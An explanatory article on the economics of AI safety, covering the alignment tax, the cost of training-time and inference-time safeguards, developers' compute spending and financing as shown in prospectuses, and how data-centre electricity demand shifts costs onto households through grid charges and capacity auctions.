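# The economics of AI safety: who pays for compute, data, energy and human labelling, and how costs shape which safety techniques get used

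## What does it cost to make an AI system safe, and how is the cost counted?

The economics of AI safety is the study of what it costs to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, who pays, and how the cost affects what developers do. The harm can come from people who misuse a system, for instance to write malware, or from the system itself, when it gives dangerous advice or acts in ways its makers did not intend. Guarding against either takes computing power, electricity, text and human judgement, which a company also needs to make its models more capable. A company that uses its chips for a week of safety tests cannot use them that week to train its next model.

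In this field, "compute" means computing time on specialised chips, mostly in data centres. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

### Where safety work enters the life of a model

Developers and hired data workers gather the text a model is trained on, clean it and remove duplicates, which can take a lot of labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Safety work can begin at this stage. For example, a developer might remove virology papers so that the model learns less about dangerous pathogens. Filtering at this scale is expensive, and it makes mistakes that can lower the quality of the remaining text.

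Pre-training is the first and longest training stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. It takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Most safety work happens later, but some researchers want to begin it here. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing synthetic (machine-made) text into the training data to give the model better tendencies from the start.

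Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour using examples, automatic scoring or preference labels, which are judgements of which of two or more answers is better. This stage needs moderate compute and a lot of human labour, although synthetic data is reducing the labour. Developers use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a "reward model" built from human preference labels. RLHF makes models more useful as well as less harmful, so its cost is hard to divide between safety and usefulness. If a labeller prefers an answer because it is both clearer and safer, there is no way to tell how much of the pay for that label went on safety.

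Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Some tests are fixed sets of questions. In others, called red-teaming, people or automated systems look for ways to make the model misbehave. Testing uses compute, experts' hours and calendar time.

The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. Every answer uses chip time and electricity, and a model that writes out long chains of reasoning uses more. Developers often add a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful requests or answers, and this needs compute too. They also keep updating the model after release, which repeats some of the post-training costs.

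### One-off costs and costs per request

Training a model is a one-time fixed cost, while inference is a cost that continues for as long as people use the model (*AI Token Futures Market*, 2026). Safety techniques can add to either cost. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) separates training-time methods, which change the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), from inference-time methods, which act on requests as they arrive.

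A safety technique that adds 20% to the cost of post-training can be much less expensive than one that adds 20% to the cost of inference. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a post-training run and then sells access to the model. Customers send a billion requests a month, and each costs one cent to answer, so inference costs $10 million a month. Technique A adds 20% to the cost of the post-training run, or $2 million, once. Technique B checks every request and adds 20% to the cost of each answer, or $2 million a month. Over a year, B costs $24 million, twelve times as much as A.

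When one technique adds a percentage to a model's post-training bill and another adds the same percentage to its lifetime inference bill, their costs have the same ratio as the two bills, here 10 to 120. Which technique costs more therefore depends on the number of users. With 20 million requests a month, a year of inference would cost $2.4 million and B would add $480,000, far less than A.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that at product scale the cost of inference determines gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. If the developer in the example charges 1.25 cents per request, it has a quarter of a cent left after that cost. Technique B reduces this amount by four fifths, while Technique A doesn't change it. The developer could raise its price, but then its customers would pay for the check or go elsewhere.

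A "one-off" cost may recur, though. *Safety Context Injection* notes that training-time methods can be expensive to iterate and may fall behind new jailbreaks, the tricks users find to get round a model's safeguards. A developer that had to repeat technique A's extra work every month would pay the same as for B.

Developers can sometimes turn one kind of cost into the other. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, improved the behaviour of models at the developer Anthropic by putting a 4,600-word prompt in front of every request. It consisted of fourteen made-up conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The model had to process all of this each time, and the prompt took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model could read at once. The researchers therefore trained a version that no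 longer needed it. Writing $C$ for the prompt and $X$ for ordinary text, they minimised

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0(X|C)$ stands for the original model's predictions with the prompt in place and $p_\theta(X)$ for the new model's predictions without it. The quantity $D_{KL}$ measures the gap between the two and is zero when they agree. After this training, which they called context distillation, the long prompt costs nothing per request. The result was slightly worse, as far as anyone could tell: contractors who compared the two versions preferred the one with the full prompt about 53% of the time.

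### Opportunity costs and costs to other people

Even the cash cost of a model depends on how one counts it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, added up the cost of chips, servers, networking and energy for the final training run. For a few models, they also included staff pay and the experiments before that run. Pricing the chip time at cloud rental rates instead gave higher totals, which they think overestimate the cost for the many developers that own their hardware.

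The cash total may be the wrong number for a decision about safety because it can leave out opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of a resource. A developer that already owns its chips pays little beyond electricity to run a safety experiment on them, but it gives up the training or sales those chips would otherwise have supported. That loss is large when customers are waiting for access, and the rental price is then a fair guide to it, but it is close to zero when the chips would otherwise sit idle overnight.

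A developer does not bear all the costs of an unsafe AI system. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated sexual images of a person who did not consent. The victim bears the harm, which isn't included in the cost of developing the product. A developer that skips a safeguard saves money partly at the expense of such people.

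Safeguards also have external costs. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines "safety cost" as the usefulness that a model's answers to harmless requests lose through safety training, and compares this loss across languages. It measures the trained model's answers against a baseline, so a model's existing weakness in a language isn't counted. The extreme case is a false refusal, in which a safeguard wrongly blocks a harmless request. The user gets no answer, while the developer may lose a little goodwill.

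### The alignment tax

The developer's share of these costs is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax, where "alignment" means making a system behave as people intend. It includes any lost capability, extra compute or delay that results from using a safety technique. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano popularised the term. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead because developers lose more than money. They describe a range from no tax, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one, to a total tax, where alignment destroys everything useful about the system. They expect the real tax to fall somewhere in between.

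Lost capability is the part that researchers measure most readily. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the whole tax this way:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A fall from 80 to 77 is a tax of 3 points. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) considers only reasoning performance and counts no tax if the score holds steady or rises. Under the formula above, a rise from 80 to 82 would be a tax of minus 2. Askell and colleagues speak of "bonuses" as well as taxes, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds an argument on the possibility of a negative tax.

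Whether safety work looks like a tax or a bonus depends a good deal on the comparison. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, observes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that it is hard to get useful work out of a raw pre-trained model, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the post-trained version. Post-training therefore looks like a gain over the raw model, though it may look like a loss when compared with a model that has the same helpfulness training and no restrictions. Safety measures applied after training can also reduce capability. In a 2026 document on its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 except when Fable 5's safety classifiers trigger, in which case it scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8.

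Making an AI system safe takes extra compute for training, testing, and checks on live requests. Leike's broader category, "development taxes", also includes researchers' time and labellers' pay. He suggests translating lost capability into compute as well, by asking how much more inference the aligned model needs to match its old performance. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, because it writes three extra answers on 10% of the work. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which would be right if the four answers came on top of an ordinary first attempt.) This method is useful because it measures lost quality in compute, but it only works where more attempts help. It can't measure the loss when a classifier blocks an answer every time.

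Delay can cost a developer money even when every step is cheap. The post-training Leike describes happens in sequence: researchers collect prompts and example answers, train on them, collect comparisons, train a reward model, train against it, and then ask people to judge the result. Each step needs debugging, and every extra day has an opportunity cost if customers would have paid to use the unaligned model. For much more advanced systems, Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* invited readers to vote on whether a careful project would take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, than one that cut every corner. This far longer delay is a conjecture that nobody has measured.

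There is no obvious way to add the three parts together. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly separates performance, cost and date, and argues that which one matters depends on the kind of competition. If the first system to arrive takes everything, a project that needs 100 more days loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI spreads gradually through the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and performance decide the outcome.

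### Does cost decide which techniques developers use?

The obvious prediction is that developers will adopt cheap safety techniques and not expensive ones. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the RLHF-trained model InstructGPT, warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. *Alignment Pretraining* agrees and counts awkward implementation as part of the tax. Leike's explanation is that customers who care about a capability will move to a rival whose model is less aligned but better at it. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He concedes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. People who develop safety techniques also have an interest in presenting their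 own as cheap.

Developers sometimes explain how cost affected their safety work. The InstructGPT paper reports that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons", although several labels on each would have helped to show where people disagreed. A company gains nothing by making up that reason, so it deserves some weight. But it concerns how thoroughly OpenAI applied a method it had already chosen. Developers have less reason to publish why they dropped a method, and they may prefer to present a commercial decision as a technical one.

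Another way to test whether cost drives adoption is to see whether a technique spreads soon after its price falls. But price and quality often improve together. If AI-written preference labels become cheaper and more accurate in the same year, and developers switch to them, we can't tell from the timing which change persuaded them.

Cases that go against the prediction are more informative. If a developer passes over a cheap method that works, cost cannot be the reason, and if it adopts an expensive one, something must outweigh the expense, perhaps a law, fear of a scandal, or a benefit to the product. This reasoning requires checking that the method works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that nearly all leading models undergo adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, while mathematical proofs of safety have seen little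 use in products. The proofs cannot yet scale to large models at any price, so their limited use doesn't show whether price matters. Content filters are a better test, because developers use them widely even though they need extra compute and some attacks get past them. To know whether the filters cost a developer more than they save, one would need to know what they save it in bad publicity, legal trouble and lost customers.

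## Who pays for the computing power, and what is it used for?

Compute is usually an AI developer's largest expense, and some of the spending figures are now public. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the maker of the Claude models had to publish before selling shares to the public.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which covers chips, data centres and power. It reported that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers, but did not break down the rest. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimated that free users accounted for at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Kahn (2026),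 in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research and development, but this is more than the whole compute bill and presumably includes salaries.

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fast. It was $7.33 billion in all of 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. In both periods, compute made up more than half of the company's operating expenses.

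Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, has made similar breakdowns for other developers. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Training and research | Answering users | Research share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
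| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93bn | at most $3.02bn | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware, partly estimated |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% | Epoch AI, from the company's prospectus |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% | Epoch AI, from the company's prospectus |

Research takes most of the compute in every row. Its share is highest at Z.ai, which had very little revenue, but it does not necessarily shrink as a company gains customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, yet the share of its compute that went to paying customers fell from as much as 44% to at most 27%. Its compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between those two half-years, and only about $1.4 billion of the increase was spent on serving paying customers.

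The OpenAI row is based on documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, including projections for the last months of the year. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI spread that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the figure. This brings the total to nearly $7 billion, excluding whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

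Estimates of this kind can be checked in one case. Epoch AI's press-based figures for Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, about 7% below the $7.33 billion later given in the prospectus. The estimate of total expenses was further off, at $9.7 billion compared with $12.65 billion in the prospectus.

### Why experiments cost more than the final training run

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small part of the company's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

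Companies rarely publish the cost of a final run, so Denain and Wu calculated it for most models from the amount of arithmetic involved:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{MFU} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and peak FLOP/s is the most that one chip can do in a second. MFU, or model FLOP utilisation, is the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu use a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for each chip. If such chips reach a quarter of their peak and cost $2 an hour, a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations needs about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs about $6.7 million.

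The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu consider prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour and, for pre-training, utilisation from 15% to 35%. The same run could then cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how far off the totals might be. To link spending to particular models, they compared a year's research spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later.

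Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre used to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, than about how much computation the training took. It therefore estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. The low end of each range (40,000 chips, 90 days, $1.50) gives $130 million, and the high end (100,000 chips, 165 days, $3) gives $1.2 billion. Even the high estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the finding that final training runs account for a minority of that spending is fairly safe.

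Most of the money goes on working out what to do in the final training run. A developer tries ideas on small models, repeats the promising ones at larger scales, generates synthetic data, and trains some models that it never releases. Many of these attempts fail, and a company at the frontier can't copy the answers because nobody else has them yet. A follower can save some of the expense by reading published papers or by training on the output of a stronger model. Followers that do this should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, although its share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds in general.

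Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people fix errors or wait for the next job, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Cottier and colleagues, whose cost study appeared in the previous section, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive final training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, or more than tenfold every three years.

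Safety research also consists largely of experiments, so it competes for compute with the other experiments that make up most research spending, as well as with final training runs. Because the experimental budget is so large, a promise to spend some percentage of "training compute" on safety could mean very different sums. For OpenAI in 2024, a tenth of spending on final training runs would have been about $50 million, and a tenth of spending on all research compute about $500 million.

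### Where the money comes from

Customers pay for much of the computing power. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, almost twice its compute bill. Kahn reports that about 80% came from businesses that pay by usage. Nearly half of all revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

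Investors cover the costs that customers' payments don't. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it had spent $9.4 billion of its investors' money. Customers paid it more than twice that in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little money, but this is true only of investors' money.

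OpenAI relies much more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited documents reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) and also checked by the Financial Times. Its revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), so customers covered 38% of the spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to press reports summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

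OpenAI expects this to change. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company forecasts $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, against spending of $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else. Customers would then pay for three quarters of the total, and investors and lenders would have to provide the other $278 billion. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to be optimistic about revenue, so investors and lenders could well have to cover a larger part.

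Two of Anthropic's investors, Amazon and Google, also rent it computing power. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add $15 billion, and Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Critics call such arrangements circular. If Google invests $1 billion and Anthropic spends it all on Google's cloud, Google gets its cash back as sales and keeps the shares. In effect, it has exchanged the use of its chips, buildings and power for those shares. But Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and Google's investment would total about $43 billion even with the further $20 billion, so Anthropic must find most of the money elsewhere.

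Lenders also supply some of the money. In one type of deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus.

The cloud companies also make models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies could put their own need for compute first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic is arranging dedicated data centres partly to depend on them less.

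### Payments that fall due whether or not the chips are used

Developers buy much of their compute years ahead, under contracts that require a minimum payment even if the chips sit idle. The guaranteed income gives the supplier enough certainty to build a data centre, and in return the developer gets a lower price and a place in the queue for chips. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036.

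Some of these commitments are more binding than others. Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, is easier to leave because from early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice. It costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

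At the end of June, Anthropic had committed to at least $265.6 billion of future purchases, excluding leases, while its customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion from it. About $69.8 billion of payments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion, so the company has to keep growing to cover these payments, even before it pays staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a developer that plans for tenfold annual growth but grows only fivefold goes bankrupt.

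Buying too little compute is also expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, about half of its compute bill, at prices well above those in its long contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributes this mainly to the short-term compute, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it still made a profit, but with a thinner margin than before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

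Long-term commitments to pay for computing power could leave safety researchers with plenty of compute but fewer colleagues if demand fell short. A company would still owe the minimum payment, so safety experiments on its spare chips would cost it almost nothing extra. But it would also be short of cash, and since it couldn't cancel the chips, it would look for savings elsewhere, such as in jobs, labelling contracts and outside testing.

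### What safety work displaces

Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It also runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The opportunity cost of safety work is therefore high, because the computing power it uses could otherwise serve customers. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic assigns its chips to wherever they are most productive, but the company doesn't disclose how it makes that choice.

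When a company is renting extra chips at short notice, the short-notice price is a better measure of what a safety experiment costs than the lower price in a long contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays $2 an hour for chips under a long contract and $4 at short notice. If a safety experiment uses a million hours on the cheaper chips, the accounts show a cost of $2 million. Without the experiment, the developer could have moved other work onto those chips and rented a million fewer hours at short notice, saving $4 million.

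If the company can't rent more chips in time, it loses sales or research instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned an average of about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. Losing a dollar's worth of that capacity would cost it less than $6.80, because a sensible company would turn away its least valuable requests first and would also save the fees it pays to cloud companies on those sales.

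Anthropic does not always put sales first either. It used about two thirds of its compute for training, research and its own purposes at a time when customers wanted more than it could supply. Evidently it was willing to give up immediate revenue for better models. Safety research therefore competes for compute more closely with capability research than with sales, since both kinds of research consist of experiments that no customer has ordered. A capability experiment has the advantage that it may lead to a product that sells. A safety experiment may do so too, if it makes a model more reliable, but much of the benefit can go to people outside the company.

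Some safety experiments can avoid competing for chips by waiting until some are idle. A safety classifier on live conversations has to run when requests come in, so it needs the most compute at the busiest times. Tests before a release can wait for spare chips only if the release can wait too.

Safety teams also benefit from a shared pool, because they can borrow thousands of chips for a week without buying any. A separate cluster would protect their work from being pushed aside, but some of its chips would sit idle between projects. A later section covers which use should give way in a shortage.

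All this is inferred from prices and contracts. It can't be confirmed from the accounts, because they don't record which projects lost chips to which others, and none of the breakdowns above lists safety separately. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Epoch AI divides spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest. A classifier that screens paid requests would presumably count as a cost of serving customers, and a safety experiment as research, alongside the capability experiments it competes with.

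A prospectus is also a sales document. Thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety, because it wants investors to see it as a normal company. If that is right, the lack of a figure for safety spending doesn't show that the spending is small. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. They may therefore spend compute on safety work that never earns back its cost, but the published accounts don't show shareholders how much of this work they are paying for.

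## Who pays for the electricity?

Developers pay for electricity directly when they run their own data centres, and through rent when they use someone else's. Either way, electricity is a small part of their computing costs. A typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Epoch AI also publishes the assumptions behind a model of such a site, which are enough to work out the power bill. The equipment runs at 71% of its full power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

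$$1{,}000{,}000 \text{ kW} \times 0.71 \times 1.14 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times \$0.0834 \approx \$590 \text{ million a year}$$

That much electricity would supply about 670,000 homes, based on the 29 kilowatt-hours a day that *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives for an average American household. Electricity accounts for roughly two thirds of the site's operating costs but only 7% of its total annual cost of $8.5 billion, which includes the price of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. The lifespan of the chips affects the total far more. The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill.

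Electricity was a minor cost for earlier models too. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. That cost included researchers' pay, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the 7% above.

### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

A new data centre needs a connection to the grid, usually with its own substation, and the extra demand may require new power lines far from the site. If the utility doesn't charge the data centre for all of this, its other customers, who may live in another state, pay the rest. In May 2026, Maryland's consumer advocate complained to federal regulators that Marylanders had to pay $2 billion of the capital cost of transmission lines for data centres that were almost all outside Maryland. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying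 for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the advocate expects this to add about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years.

Data centres also add to the demand for electricity. Grid operators then have to use more expensive power plants more often, which raises the wholesale price for everyone, and eventually somebody has to build new plants.

The best-documented effect comes through capacity auctions. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale electricity markets for 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. Through auctions normally held three years ahead, it pays power plant owners to be ready when demand peaks. Every successful bidder in an area gets the same price, so a little extra demand can raise the cost of all the capacity PJM buys. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, found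 that demand from new large users raised the total cost of one auction by 82.1%, while PJM bought only 0.7% more capacity.

In New Jersey, PJM charges electricity suppliers for capacity, the suppliers build the charge into their prices, and local utilities collect the money from households. The auction price for New Jersey was $53.60 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of demand at the busiest times, the cost would rise from about $5 a month to about $25. The actual increases were similar. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that in June 2025 the regulator called capacity prices "the main driver" of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month.

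Data centres caused only part of that increase. Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's markets, calculates in *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) that data centres' effect on the capacity auctions added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, or 9.7% of the total. For a household that uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day, this comes to about $10 a month. Many customers pay less at first because their suppliers bought power in advance at fixed prices, but the figure leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices.

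Data centres caused only part of the rise in PJM's wholesale power costs in early 2026, though Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) attributes all of it to them. Total costs in the first half of the year were $38.34 per megawatt-hour higher than a year earlier. The $11.11 is at most 29% of that increase, and fuel costs and congested power lines also contributed.

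Customers also pay for data centres that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that the market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, including $6.2 billion for sites still to be built. Some industry observers therefore blame PJM's forecasts for the high prices. Ostrovsky notes that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts. PJM's forecasts have a mixed record. Lahvis and colleagues report that demand in summer 2025 was 12% and 14% above forecast in two areas and 2% and 12% below it in two others, while in three more the expected large users did not materialise.

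The high prices meant to attract new power plants have so far mostly enriched the owners of existing ones. PJM's auction in July 2026 fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target and brought in only 525 megawatts of new or expanded capacity. A data centre can open in two or three years, but new gas plants in PJM's region have waited an average of 7.4 years just to get from an application to a connection agreement, and gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs.

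### When large users lower bills

A data centre can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, since poles, wires and substations cost nearly the same however much power flows through them. A large new customer can take over part of that cost. ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer from an association of grid engineers, gives the general rule that other customers' rates tend to fall if the new customer brings in more revenue than it costs to serve. As a formula,

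$$\Delta r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}}{Q}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the change in other customers' rates, $C_{\text{new}}$ is the added cost of serving the data centre, $R_{\text{new}}$ is what it pays and $Q$ is the amount of electricity the others use. Suppose they use 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 10 cents each. A data centre that pays $120 million and adds $70 million of costs saves them $50 million, so their rate falls to 9.5 cents. If it adds $200 million of costs, their rate rises to 10.8 cents. If the utility spends the $70 million and the data centre never opens, they pay 10.7 cents.

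Researchers at the consultancy Brattle Group and the Energy Systems Integration Group modelled one very large electricity user under dozens of conditions. Adding this user cut other customers' rates by about 6% in the best case and raised them by about 9% in the worst, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The result depended mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the user arrived as promised, and how much the rules required it to pay.

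The quantitative studies reviewed in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, found no systematic shift of costs from data centres onto other customers. E3 had earlier found none in Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. Prices also rose more slowly than the national average between 2020 and 2025 in several states with many data centres. But developers may have chosen those states because they had cheap power and room on the grid, in which case the data centres did not cause the slower price rises. Past experience may also be a poor guide to the next few years, because spare capacity is limited and the grid operator PJM expects demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 of them.

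### The dispute over who should pay

In most markets, a new buyer who pushes up the price owes the other buyers nothing. On this view, households have no special claim to cheap electricity, and the higher price is a transfer from buyers to sellers. The argument is weaker when suppliers can't add capacity in response to the higher price. Households then pay more for years without getting more reliable service, while the companies that caused the shortage pay only their own share of the higher price. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to leave forecast data-centre demand out of its capacity auctions and require data centres to bring their own new generation.

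On 18 June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. The operators had to address how to prevent costs from shifting between transmission customers, make those costs public, study new connections faster, and provide services for users that can cut their demand. FERC left it to the states to prevent cost shifting among retail customers. Even if a grid operator charges the right utility for a new line, a state regulator decides how much of the charge households pay.

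The operators' November replies, which are still proposals, have much in common, including deposits and contracts for recovering the cost of upgrades. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that they differ on who pays which costs and on whether a data centre must bring its own power.

PJM also wants to buy about 6.8 gigawatts of new supply under contracts of up to 15 years. The Energy News Beat puts the cost at no more than $1.38 billion a year. PJM's first plan spread this cost over all customers in each area. In September, FERC suspended the plan for five months because dividing the cost this way might be unjust, and the Department of Energy argued that large users should pay instead of households. In October, Phillips reports, PJM proposed to divide the cost according to each area's growth in large users. That would protect households in places without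 data centres, but households near one would still depend on their state's rules for protection.

States have several ways to protect other electricity customers. A minimum bill makes a data centre pay for a certain amount of service even if it uses less, and collateral covers the utility if the project fails. Both help when a utility builds equipment for a customer that never arrives. New Jersey passed a law in 2026 that lets data centres offset their demand by paying other customers to use less when supplies are tight.

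Developers have also made promises. In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres by paying higher monthly electricity charges. It also promised to bring enough new generation online to match its needs and, until then, to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on prices. The promise about prices is harder to check, because one company's effect on an auction price across 13 states depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic has to work this out with utilities and outside experts.

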